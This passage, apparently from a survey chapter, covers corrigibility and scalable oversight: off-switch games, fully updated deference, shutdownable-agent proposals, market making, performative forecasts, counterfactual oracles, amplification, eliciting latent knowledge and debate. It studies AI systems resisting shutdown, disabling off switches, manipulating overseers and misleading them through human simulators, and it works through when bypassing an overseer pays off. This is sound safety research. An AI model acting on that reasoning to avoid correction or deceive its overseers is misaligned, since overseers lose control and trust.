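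Suppose she gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The robot therefore defers to an overseer who is wrong 30 percent of the time, since waiting is worth 3, but bypasses one who is wrong half the time, since waiting is worth 1.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a more general formula, with separate error rates for blocking good actions and allowing bad ones. If these rates are b and m, waiting in our example is worth 6 − 6b − 4m. An overseer who approves everything has b = 0 and m = 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Careless approvals alone therefore can't make the robot bypass her, but too much caution can. If she stops every bad action but also blocks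 70 percent of the good ones, waiting is worth only 1.8, and the robot bypasses her.

The robot's confidence matters as much as her reliability. If it thinks the action is good with probability q, and q is at least 0.5, the same calculation shows that it defers only while e is less than 1 − q, the chance that going ahead would be a mistake. A robot that is 99 percent sure defers only to someone who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. This is sometimes what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

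The off-switch game doesn't need complete prediction either. The robot needs an estimate of how often the overseer is wrong, but it doesn't need to know what she will decide about this particular action. It must also believe that her decision depends on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, her decision would carry no information, and waiting for it would never have a higher expected value than the better of the robot's other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

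### When the agent can work out the verdict itself

The robot has no reason to wait if it can already compute what the overseer would say. With a perfect overseer, it could act when she would say yes and switch itself off when she would say no. This is worth 6, the same as asking her. If asking has any drawback, such as a minute's delay, the robot does better by not asking. Complete prediction of the overseer therefore removes the incentive on which this proposal depends.

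The robot may even have a reason to resist her if it learns the true value of the action and she sometimes errs. If she is wrong 10 percent of the time, waiting for her verdict is worth 5, but a robot that knows whether the action is good can get 6 by deciding for itself. The same reason applies if the robot only expects to know this after watching her for a month. If waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, staying on for the month is worth 6, compared with 5 for submitting to her verdict today.

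Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this objection as a reply from MIRI (Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute) to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game. In the post's opening dialogue, an AI that is supposed to serve human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. It might consult people about the colour, but nothing they did would make it reconsider making paperclips.

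One possible defence is that a robot could know someone's utility function exactly and still lack some crucial fact that she knows, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. This gives the robot a reason to ask her, but only until it learns the fact. Another is that an agent which really has learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. This is true, but the switch is there in case the agent is confident and wrong, and the agent can't tell that case apart from being confident and right.

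Lawvere's theorem can be used to prove that complete prediction is impossible, but that proof does not protect the overseer. She can defy any prediction she hears, but the agent can keep its prediction to itself, and it doesn't have to be right every time. In the example, the agent stops deferring as soon as it is less likely than she is to be wrong about the action, which takes only ordinary competence.

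### Wrong values and private information

The paperclip example involves an agent whose possible values don't include the right ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out how this kind of programming error affects the off-switch argument. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot learns what a person wants from her behaviour.

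In Carey's games, only the human knows whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. A risky action is really worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing it learns about θ from the human can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so its choice is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case were worth the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

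Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to obey it. Predicting the overseer perfectly wouldn't help either, because the agent could know exactly when she would order it to shut down and still think disobeying was better for her.

Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown second, which yields 1 if the agent works properly and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the agent can avoid the states in which the button works. A simple form of utility indifference is a fragile solution because the agent lets itself be shut down if avoiding the button slightly lowers its utility, but avoids the button if doing so slightly raises its utility, for example because it can reuse the button's parts. Carey concludes that obedience should depend on as little as possible, such as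 one small verified module, rather than on an error-free description of everything people might value.

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files with an AI's help. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

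| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her, the best she can do is allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. So the best policy bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and has the same payoffs as the AI.

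Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems. If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, the best policy has the AI run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Letting the AI send her a wider range of messages can also reduce deference.

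In an optimal pair of policies, each party's choices take the other's whole policy into account. In the file example, the human can infer from the AI's waiting that the code is modern, but only if she knows in which cases the AI waits. This is close to complete mutual prediction within a small, finite game. It doesn't lead to a contradiction because both parties have the same payoff, so neither has a reason to defy the other's expectations, and an optimal pair is a fixed point.

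Finding such a pair is NP-hard in general, so real people and AI systems may not find one. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who ignores what the AI's waiting reveals. The AI can then compute its best policy efficiently, and giving the human more information can still make the AI defer less. The game assumes a single round, free human feedback and identical payoffs. How often such cases arise in practice is an open question.

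### Deference as a value of its own

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, follows a strategy close to Carey's advice. Instead of deriving deference from uncertainty about human values, the design rewards the agent for deferring. It adds up five utilities, each with its own weight:

| Utility, from highest weight to lowest | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval scores +1, and acting alone or switching itself off scores −1 |
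| Switch access | The agent expects the off switch to work as well after its move as before |
| Truthfulness | Every statement the agent makes is true (+1), with a single falsehood scoring −1 |
| Low impact | The move leaves a range of other measures, such as the power supply, unchanged |
| Task | The work is useful, with a value between −B and B |

The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that lower-ranked utilities can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and B is 1. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 10 = 20 from deference. Acting could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task. It gains nothing from switch access, which is already at its maximum when the agent waits. The most the agent could gain by acting is therefore 19, which is less than 20, so it waits.

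The limit B on the value of the task is essential. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) illustrates what can happen without one, using a simulation in which a "child" agent earns its own rewards and a reward for serving a "mother", whose requests interrupt it. When the child can switch the mother off permanently, it does so if the reward for care falls below about 0.82 times its own reward. A fixed reward for care therefore stops protecting the supervisor once the agent's own reward grows large enough.

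Nayebi's Theorem 1 guarantees that, in a single round of the partially observable game, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements and minimises its impact, and then does the task as well as these constraints allow. The guarantee holds whatever each party knows and however irrational the overseer is. The agent needs a model of the world to predict how its move will affect the switch and the other measures, but it doesn't need to predict the overseer's verdict or estimate her error rate. Even an agent that knew her verdict in advance would wait, so fully updated deference is no longer a problem.

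But an agent that always defers may not be useful. If the overseer in the earlier example is wrong 70 percent of the time, waiting for her is worth 6 − 7 = −1, but this agent waits anyway. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, the design needs an overseer who presses the switch whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown, and a shutdown that isn't harmful on average.

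Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to several rounds, to utilities learned with some error, and to an agent that plans slightly less than optimally. It puts an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. However, it applies only to agents that care very little about the future. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as one now. The theorem requires each safety margin, the amount by which a safe choice beats an unsafe one within a round, to be larger than anything the agent could gain later by being unsafe. The condition is:

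margin > 2Mγ/(1 − γ)

Here, M is the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The margin for low impact is at most w, the weight on low impact. Three other weights are larger than w, so M is more than 4w. The condition therefore implies w > 8wγ/(1 − γ), which means γ < 1/9. The agent has to care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one, and an agent this short-sighted already has little reason to resist shutdown.

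The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because it multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. For γ = 0.05 and five rounds, this factor is about 168,000, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. Theorem 3 separately guarantees a net benefit, but only if the task's value equals its maximum B even in the worst safe case and there is no error at all.

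The theorem assumes that any successor the agent creates inherits the same five utilities. This avoids having to predict arbitrary successors, but it builds the fourth criterion into the model, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent would choose to meet it. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, although checks over a fixed horizon are still feasible, as the section on certification explains.

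An obvious objection is that this design hard-codes deference. Theorem 1 shows, unsurprisingly, that an agent which values waiting for approval above everything else will wait for approval. The difficult part is building an agent that values waiting for approval in the intended sense. Soares and colleagues had already argued against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the switch, because an agent that still wants to deceive will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

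The best reply comes from Carey's example. Deference that an agent derives from its beliefs about human values is only as reliable as those beliefs, and one sign error can remove that deference. A direct reward for waiting doesn't depend on what the agent thinks of the action. Nayebi also argues that the design reduces the remaining problem to the standard machine learning task of measuring the five quantities accurately. For example, existing tests of factual accuracy might be used to measure truthfulness.

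This seems a good reason to write deference in by hand, but it doesn't fully answer Soares and colleagues. A learned measure of deference might rate an agent as fully deferential even if it asks for approval in terms the overseer can't understand. The overseer would also have to approve every action, which defeats much of the purpose of an autonomous agent.

### Agents that don't compare long lives with short ones

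Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that good values alone won't make an agent accept human control. An agent that considers its goal settled and sees no value in being corrected will treat a possible human override as an obstacle, whatever the goal. Caring about human welfare rules out destroying humanity, but it may not rule out manipulating the few people who can override the agent, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total. Clark accepts that, under the conditions of the off-switch game, an agent uncertain about its goals may prefer to defer. The argument also doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, which can't rank every pair of outcomes.

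Utility indifference depends on an exact balance that a small gain can upset. Incomplete preferences might avoid this, because lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will choose whichever comes with an extra penny, but an extra penny in pay won't usually settle the choice for someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician.

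Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent can prefer one way of spending ten days to another, but has no preference between any ten-day trajectory and any twenty-day one. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

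For example, suppose that an agent can leave its off switch alone or pay 1 unit of utility to block it:

| | Value if shut down early | Value if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the switch | 3 | 9 | 5% |

An ordinary agent calculates that leaving the switch alone is worth 7 and blocking it is worth 8.7, so it blocks the switch. An agent with Neutrality+ ignores the last column. Leaving the switch alone is better whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent leaves it alone. *The Shutdown Problem* sets out an earlier form of the proposal, with a related principle called Timestep Dominance. Under this principle, an agent never chooses an option that is worse for some shutdown time and no better for any other.

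In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents with a reward function that gives less reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. This encourages the agent to vary the length while still pursuing its goal effectively at each length. The researchers expect the resulting agents not to spend resources on making one length more likely than another.

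This approach requires less knowledge of the overseer than the off-switch game does. The agent doesn't need to estimate her values, her error rate or even the probability that she will press the switch. Its willingness to be shut down doesn't depend on uncertainty about what she wants, so learning more about her doesn't weaken it. The agent does have to estimate what each option would achieve for each length, which includes predicting its own later actions. Every length must also remain possible under each option, because the expected value given an impossible length is undefined.

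The approach has a gap similar to the one Carey found in utility indifference. If the agent could dismantle the switch and use the parts to do slightly better at every length, comparing outcomes of the same length would favour dismantling it. Neutrality about length stops the agent from giving anything up to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the switch working.

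## Models trained to predict what the overseer will conclude

Some proposals train a model solely to predict the conclusion its overseer would reach with more time, arguments or help than she has. Developers then use the model's answers in place of hers. If this worked, people could supervise tasks that they can't check unaided, a goal that researchers call scalable oversight. Corrigibility proposals, by contrast, mostly try to control what an agent does with its knowledge of the overseer.

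### Market making

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed market making in 2020. It involves a person and two models. The forecaster, M, estimates the probability that the person will end up answering yes to some question. The adversary, Adv, writes text for her to read. Training on one question goes as follows:

1. M reads the question and gives a forecast, say a 60 percent chance that she will answer yes.
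2. Adv writes whatever argument or evidence will move M's forecast furthest, in either direction.
3. M reads this text and gives a new forecast, say 30 percent.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the text gets longer each time.
5. The person reads everything Adv has written and gives her answer.

The developers score all of M's forecasts against the overseer's final answer, and they reward Adv at each step for how far the forecast moved. After training, they throw Adv away and use M alone. In a more general version, M forecasts the overseer's answer to any question, not just yes-or-no questions.

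The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Suppose the price is 50 cents, and a trader with $100 knows of an argument that will raise the probability to 80 percent. The trader buys 200 shares and then publishes the argument, which makes the shares worth $160 on average. If no such trade is available, the price must already reflect every argument that anyone could publish. In the same way, if nothing the adversary Adv could write would change the model M's forecast of what a person will conclude, the forecast should match what the person would think after hearing everything.

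This assumes that her belief eventually settles, and that M can tell from the question alone where it will settle. But she might keep changing her mind for as long as new arguments arrive. Adv might also find a message that persuades her to stop reading, so that she never sees a reply to it. Training can also only use questions that someone settles in a reasonable time. One commenter asked what M would do with a question like "Is liberal democracy a good idea?", put to an educated person in 1690. People have argued about that question ever since. Hubinger replied that M's behaviour on slower questions would depend on facts about neural networks that we don't really know. He also accepts that her belief could settle on a wrong answer, if some false arguments stay more convincing than the true ones even after she has heard every reply.

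Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, used an example about coins to raise a further problem. A person has to estimate how many coins in a large set show heads, but can look at only one at a time. She counts the heads she has seen and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads. Suppose 70 out of 100 coins are heads and Adv can show her only ten. If Adv picks them at random, she sees seven heads on average and answers 7 + 45 = 52. M's best forecast of her answer is therefore about 52, even though M can see all the coins and could have said 70.

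Shah suspected that training might not settle on the truth even if Adv had room to show every coin. If M gives the right number at once and never changes it, Adv earns nothing. Adv can earn more by deciding at random whether to show a coin, because M then can't know in advance what the person will see. Hubinger replied that Adv should be myopic, meaning that it takes M as it is and makes the largest move available now, ignoring how its habits affect what M learns. Myopia would also stop Adv from releasing information in tiny pieces to collect more rewards. Shah questioned whether the training would produce such an adversary, and nothing in the reward guarantees it.

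### How much market making could compute

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks schemes by the hardest problems on which a person could trust the trained model. It treats the person as a polynomial-time algorithm, so the number of steps she takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, gives these results, among others:

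| Scheme | Class it reaches | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an unaided person | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Market making | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Market making with pointers | R | Solvable by some program that always halts |

Pointers are references to passages that may be too long for the person to read in full.

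In the proofs, the person can rely on M's forecasts for other questions. Suppose she can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. She listens only to arguments of the form "M forecasts 40 for the first half and 35 for the second half, so the total is 75". If M is right about both halves but wrong about the whole list, Adv can move the forecast by pointing to the halves. M is right about lists of one number, because she can check those herself. So, by induction, the only forecaster that Adv can't exploit is right about every list. The same reasoning works for any computation that halts, with induction on the number of remaining steps instead of the length of the list.

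These results assume that M is optimal, however much computation that takes, and that the person can consult M during training and knows which arguments to ignore. An optimal M answers correctly, but the person may be unable to check the answer. No practical model can be optimal for all of EXP, which includes the question of whether a program halts within T steps. By the earlier bound on predictors, answering that question can take roughly T steps, and T may have 30 digits. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* concluded that safety arguments about optimal models don't show that any machine we could build is safe. Hubinger agreed that market making would need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal.

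Shah objected to letting the person trust M on questions she can't verify. M might answer that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2, and that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8. These false answers form a fixed point because each supports the other, and a person who can check only the step between them won't find an error. The list example avoids such circles because every argument refers to a shorter list, but outside arithmetic it is often unclear which of two questions is simpler. Shah thought it plausible that some other argument would usually break the circle. If the person doesn't trust M at all, she has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone. Shah compared this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, which would make market making weaker than debate.

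Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, also doubted that R was the right result. He expected the class to shrink once the analysis included practical obstacles, such as limited human data for training, though he said he had no formal version of this intuition. The objections seem strong enough that the table should be read as ranking idealized versions of the proposals.

M could be useful without predicting what the person would conclude after every possible argument. It could give probabilities for what she will think after, say, twenty arguments. This prediction has a finite horizon, and developers can test it, but the answers would be only as good as her judgement after twenty arguments.

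More recent versions also predict where an exchange will settle. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has language models trade on a claim until the price reflects their collective belief, which could still be false. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model take turns offering information to the person making the decision. After hearing everything, she rewards each copy for how much it improved her decision. At equilibrium, the first copy offers something that no later copy can profitably answer, so the others stay silent.

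This is not necessarily the best information. Suppose one fact would lead her to the right decision, a second, misleading fact undermines the first at little cost, and a third, which restores the first, costs 100 to produce. The first copy doesn't mention the helpful fact because defending it would cost too much. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that her decision can be stable but wrong.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

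The person may react to M's forecast as well as to arguments. If she sees a forecast that she will almost certainly approve a design after careful thought, she may approve it without thinking carefully. A prediction that influences its own outcome is called performative.

Suppose a model announces the probability p that a supplier will go bankrupt. Customers read the forecast and some of them leave, so the actual chance becomes q = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is the fixed point, p = 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Now suppose that the developers train the model with the quadratic score, which imposes a loss of (1 − p)² if the bankruptcy happens and p² if it doesn't. When the forecast has no influence, the expected loss is lowest at the true probability, which is why forecasters use this score. We can write the expected loss as:

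(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures the forecast's error, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. In our example, the model's forecast affects both:

| Announced p | Resulting chance q | Error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

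The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best report is 0, although the supplier then has a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt. The model gets a better score by making the world easier to predict, even if it has no preference about suppliers. Hudson (2025) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that, in the worst case, dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that this example is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. For events with two outcomes, special scoring rules can bring the best report as close to honesty as we like if we know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But these rules penalize mistakes near some probabilities vastly more than mistakes near others.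 With human forecasters, this might mean paying millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

A model trained only on past records may never learn to exploit its influence, because its forecasts had no effect on those records. Hudson lists several ways the problem could still arise. For example, the model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or companies might keep whichever models score best once deployed.

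Developers can also change what training rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while updating the forecast, so no update rewards the model for changing them, and then repeat the process with the new probabilities. If the model first forecasts a bankruptcy chance of 0, the actual chance is 0.2, so it learns to forecast 0.2. The chance then becomes 0.3, and the next forecasts are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, which approach 0.4.

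This method needs only probabilities, but it can leave more than one possible answer. In another example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers' reactions make forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent self-fulfilling. Repeated retraining leads to 10 percent from any starting forecast below 60 percent, and to 90 percent from any above it. Both forecasts are honest, but the choice between them would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

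### When the overseer does the opposite

Retraining can't find a fixed point if there isn't one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so there is no fixed point. The government behaves like a contrary program even though it is only responding sensibly to a warning, not trying to prove the forecaster wrong.

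This example depends on the sudden change at one half. If an overseer heard a forecast that she would approve a plan with probability p, and then approved it with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. Whenever her probability of approval varies continuously with the forecast, there is a fixed point, where the two are equal. Reflective oracles, covered in a later section, also use randomness to avoid contradiction.

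If the reaction does jump, the forecaster can make a separate forecast for each action. The forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government decides, because it influences infections only through that decision. Conditional forecasts don't require the model to predict the overseer. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can influence which, not how, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

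Training these models is difficult because nobody sees what would have happened under the action not taken. Hudson considers a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Retraining on the results never settles, because a forecast of 90 percent leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20 percent, and a forecast of 20 percent leads to none, which raises it back to 90. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 percent, which is as close to 90 as the model can get without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

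Asking the model to forecast the risk both with and without care doesn't fix this. The model can truthfully forecast 90 percent without care and falsely forecast an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds care, so it has no outcomes that could show the second forecast is false. Under the quadratic score, the model's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it is honest and the patients get care.

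Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't reliably produce honest forecasts when a forecast can influence the outcome. One of their alternatives scores the forecaster partly on how good the outcome is for the decision maker, which requires her to specify what she values. Hudson's solution avoids this requirement by having two or more forecasters compete. With two, each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. An outcome that is easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the decision maker towards it.

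Suppose both forecasters falsely claim that care raises the risk to 95 percent, and the hospital judges each action by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster switches to the honest figure of 20 percent, the hospital gives the care and the honest forecaster easily outscores its rival. Exaggerating the benefits of care fails too, because the hospital would act on the exaggeration and the results would show that the forecast was wrong. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and that the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that don't favour particular actions or outcomes, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this.

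Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary training, the models learned to influence the decision maker. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive training, both kept improving, and the training could also remove manipulation a model had already learned. The experiments are encouraging, but the theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, whereas real forecasters will often have different information.

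### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which estimates what would happen if nobody saw its answer. During training, developers sometimes delete an answer unread, and they score the oracle only on those answers. Influencing its readers therefore cannot raise the oracle's score, because the score never depends on what they do after reading an answer. The oracle needs to estimate only a probability for one specified situation, and no fixed point has to exist.

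Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer is not in the situation it describes. Suppose the supplier has a 30 percent chance of bankruptcy if nobody publishes a forecast. A counterfactual oracle reports 0.3, and if customers react to this as before, the chance becomes 0.35. The objection matters less for warnings. In the Covid-19 example, the oracle would report that many infections are coming, which the government needs to know even though its response will make the report false.

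Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted and acted on some part of it. At least one such set always exists, and the oracle reports the smallest. If we require the set to be an interval, and if readers never react more extremely to a range than to the single numbers within it, the oracle in our example reports the interval from 0.3 (the chance with no forecast) to 0.4 (the fixed point).

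The rule is meant to leave the oracle no choice between several self-fulfilling answers, since a capable system could use that choice to steer events. Heitzig suggests it for the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, where people would otherwise have to specify criteria for choosing among such answers. But a guaranteed answer may convey very little. If the government reacts against every forecast, the smallest set includes both 0 and 1, so the oracle can report only that there may or may not be many infections.

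Hubinger recognised that market making needs a counterfactual forecaster. The forecaster, M, should predict what the person would conclude from the arguments, without relying on her to read and believe the prediction. This is harder to maintain in the more powerful versions of market making, because they require her to treat M's forecasts on other questions as evidence.

### Iterated amplification

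Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. It also trains models to predict what a person would answer, but it builds the predictors one after another. The first model, M₁, learns to imitate a person working alone. The person then answers harder questions with the help of several copies of M₁, and M₂ learns to imitate the person working with that help. M₃ learns to imitate the person helped by M₂, and so on.

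If the person can add only two numbers, M₁ learns to add two numbers. To add four, she gives two to each of two copies of M₁ and adds their answers, and M₂ learns to add four numbers in one step. After ten rounds, the model can add 1,024 numbers, although the person never added more than two at a time.

This order prevents the contradiction behind Lawvere's theorem. Suppose the person always asks her assistant how she will answer, so that she can say the opposite. She can't consult the model that will predict her present answer, because it doesn't exist yet, so she contradicts the previous one instead. If M₁ answers yes, she says no, so M₂ learns to answer no. After consulting M₂, she says yes, so M₃ learns to answer yes. Each model correctly imitates the process it was trained on, so there is no contradiction, but the answers alternate forever.

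The problem returns if we ask what the models approach after infinitely many rounds. A final model M would have to imitate a person who is helped by M itself. If H(x, M) is her answer to question x with that help, the requirement is:

M(x) = H(x, M) for every question x

This is a fixed-point equation, and no M satisfies it if the person is contrary and M always gives a definite answer. Researchers call the idealised limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows that amplification reaches the same complexity classes as market making. Its proofs are about this limit, and they assume that the person consults the same model that is learning from her and that the model has reached the fixed point.

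If every question leads only to simpler ones that someone can eventually answer directly, the equation has one solution, and each question needs only a finite number of rounds. If the breakdown is circular, the equation can have many solutions. Suppose the person finds 100 + 100 by asking for 2 × 100, and finds 2 × 100 by asking for 100 + 100. If an early model answers 150, every later model will repeat it, just as they would repeat the correct answer, 200. Hubinger noted that whatever selects among such fixed points could have great power over the result, which is also Heitzig's worry about oracles.

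Amplification does not require complete prediction if the developers stop after a fixed number of rounds, because each model only has to imitate, with reasonable accuracy, a process that has already produced examples to learn from. Small errors still accumulate. For example, adding 128 numbers in pairs takes 127 additions, and if each has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 28 percent.

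### The human simulator

Even a model that predicts the overseer perfectly may mislead her. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its overseer watches through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal representation of the vault may register the theft, but the overseer sees nothing wrong. If she asks whether the diamond is still there, a model trained to predict her conclusion could answer yes.

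*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two ways a trained model might answer. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents, so it answers no. A human simulator reports what a person would infer from the evidence she can see, so it answers yes.

Training on the overseer's own answers can't reliably separate a human simulator from a direct translator. Suppose she labels 1,000 examples and a trick fools her in 20. Both models agree with her on the other 980, but only the human simulator agrees with her on those 20, so training on her labels favours it. Removing the 20 mistakes would only make the two models score equally. Predicting the overseer better doesn't help, because a more accurate human simulator also reproduces her mistakes more accurately.

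Market making and amplification produce human simulators by design. They try to make this harmless by improving the person the model simulates. In the vault example, Adv could point out that someone has covered the camera, and M's forecast would fall if this would convince the overseer. But if she could not confirm it and found it no more credible than a false alarm, M would correctly forecast that she would still believe the diamond was there.

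In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) look for ways to use predictive models safely without solving this problem. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world and try to choose conditions under which the text it predicts would be useful. They also warn of potentially fatal safety problems, particularly when the model predicts text that other AI systems would write.

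The problem was still open in 2026. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method in which developers train a model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. Once the model is in use, they ask it to answer as though the evaluator were ideal. The paper cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from a model's internal activity without labelled examples. These findings make it plausible that the model has the knowledge the method is meant to elicit. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly. The model might instead learn to simulate an evaluator only a little more careful than the best one it has seen, who could still be fooled by a more convincing picture.

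Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state the goal more formally: the model should give the person the information she would value most if she knew everything the model knows. Their mechanism does not achieve this, as the example of the third fact shows.

A direct translator would have to understand the overseer's questions, but it would not need to predict her verdict. She would not need to predict its answers either. It would be enough for her to know that its answers follow what it represents internally, even when she can't check them. A high score on questions she can check is not evidence of this, since a human simulator would score at least as well.

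## Debate and the need to model the opponent

An overseer who can't check an AI system's answer may still be able to settle a narrow dispute about one part of it. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, is based on this idea. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

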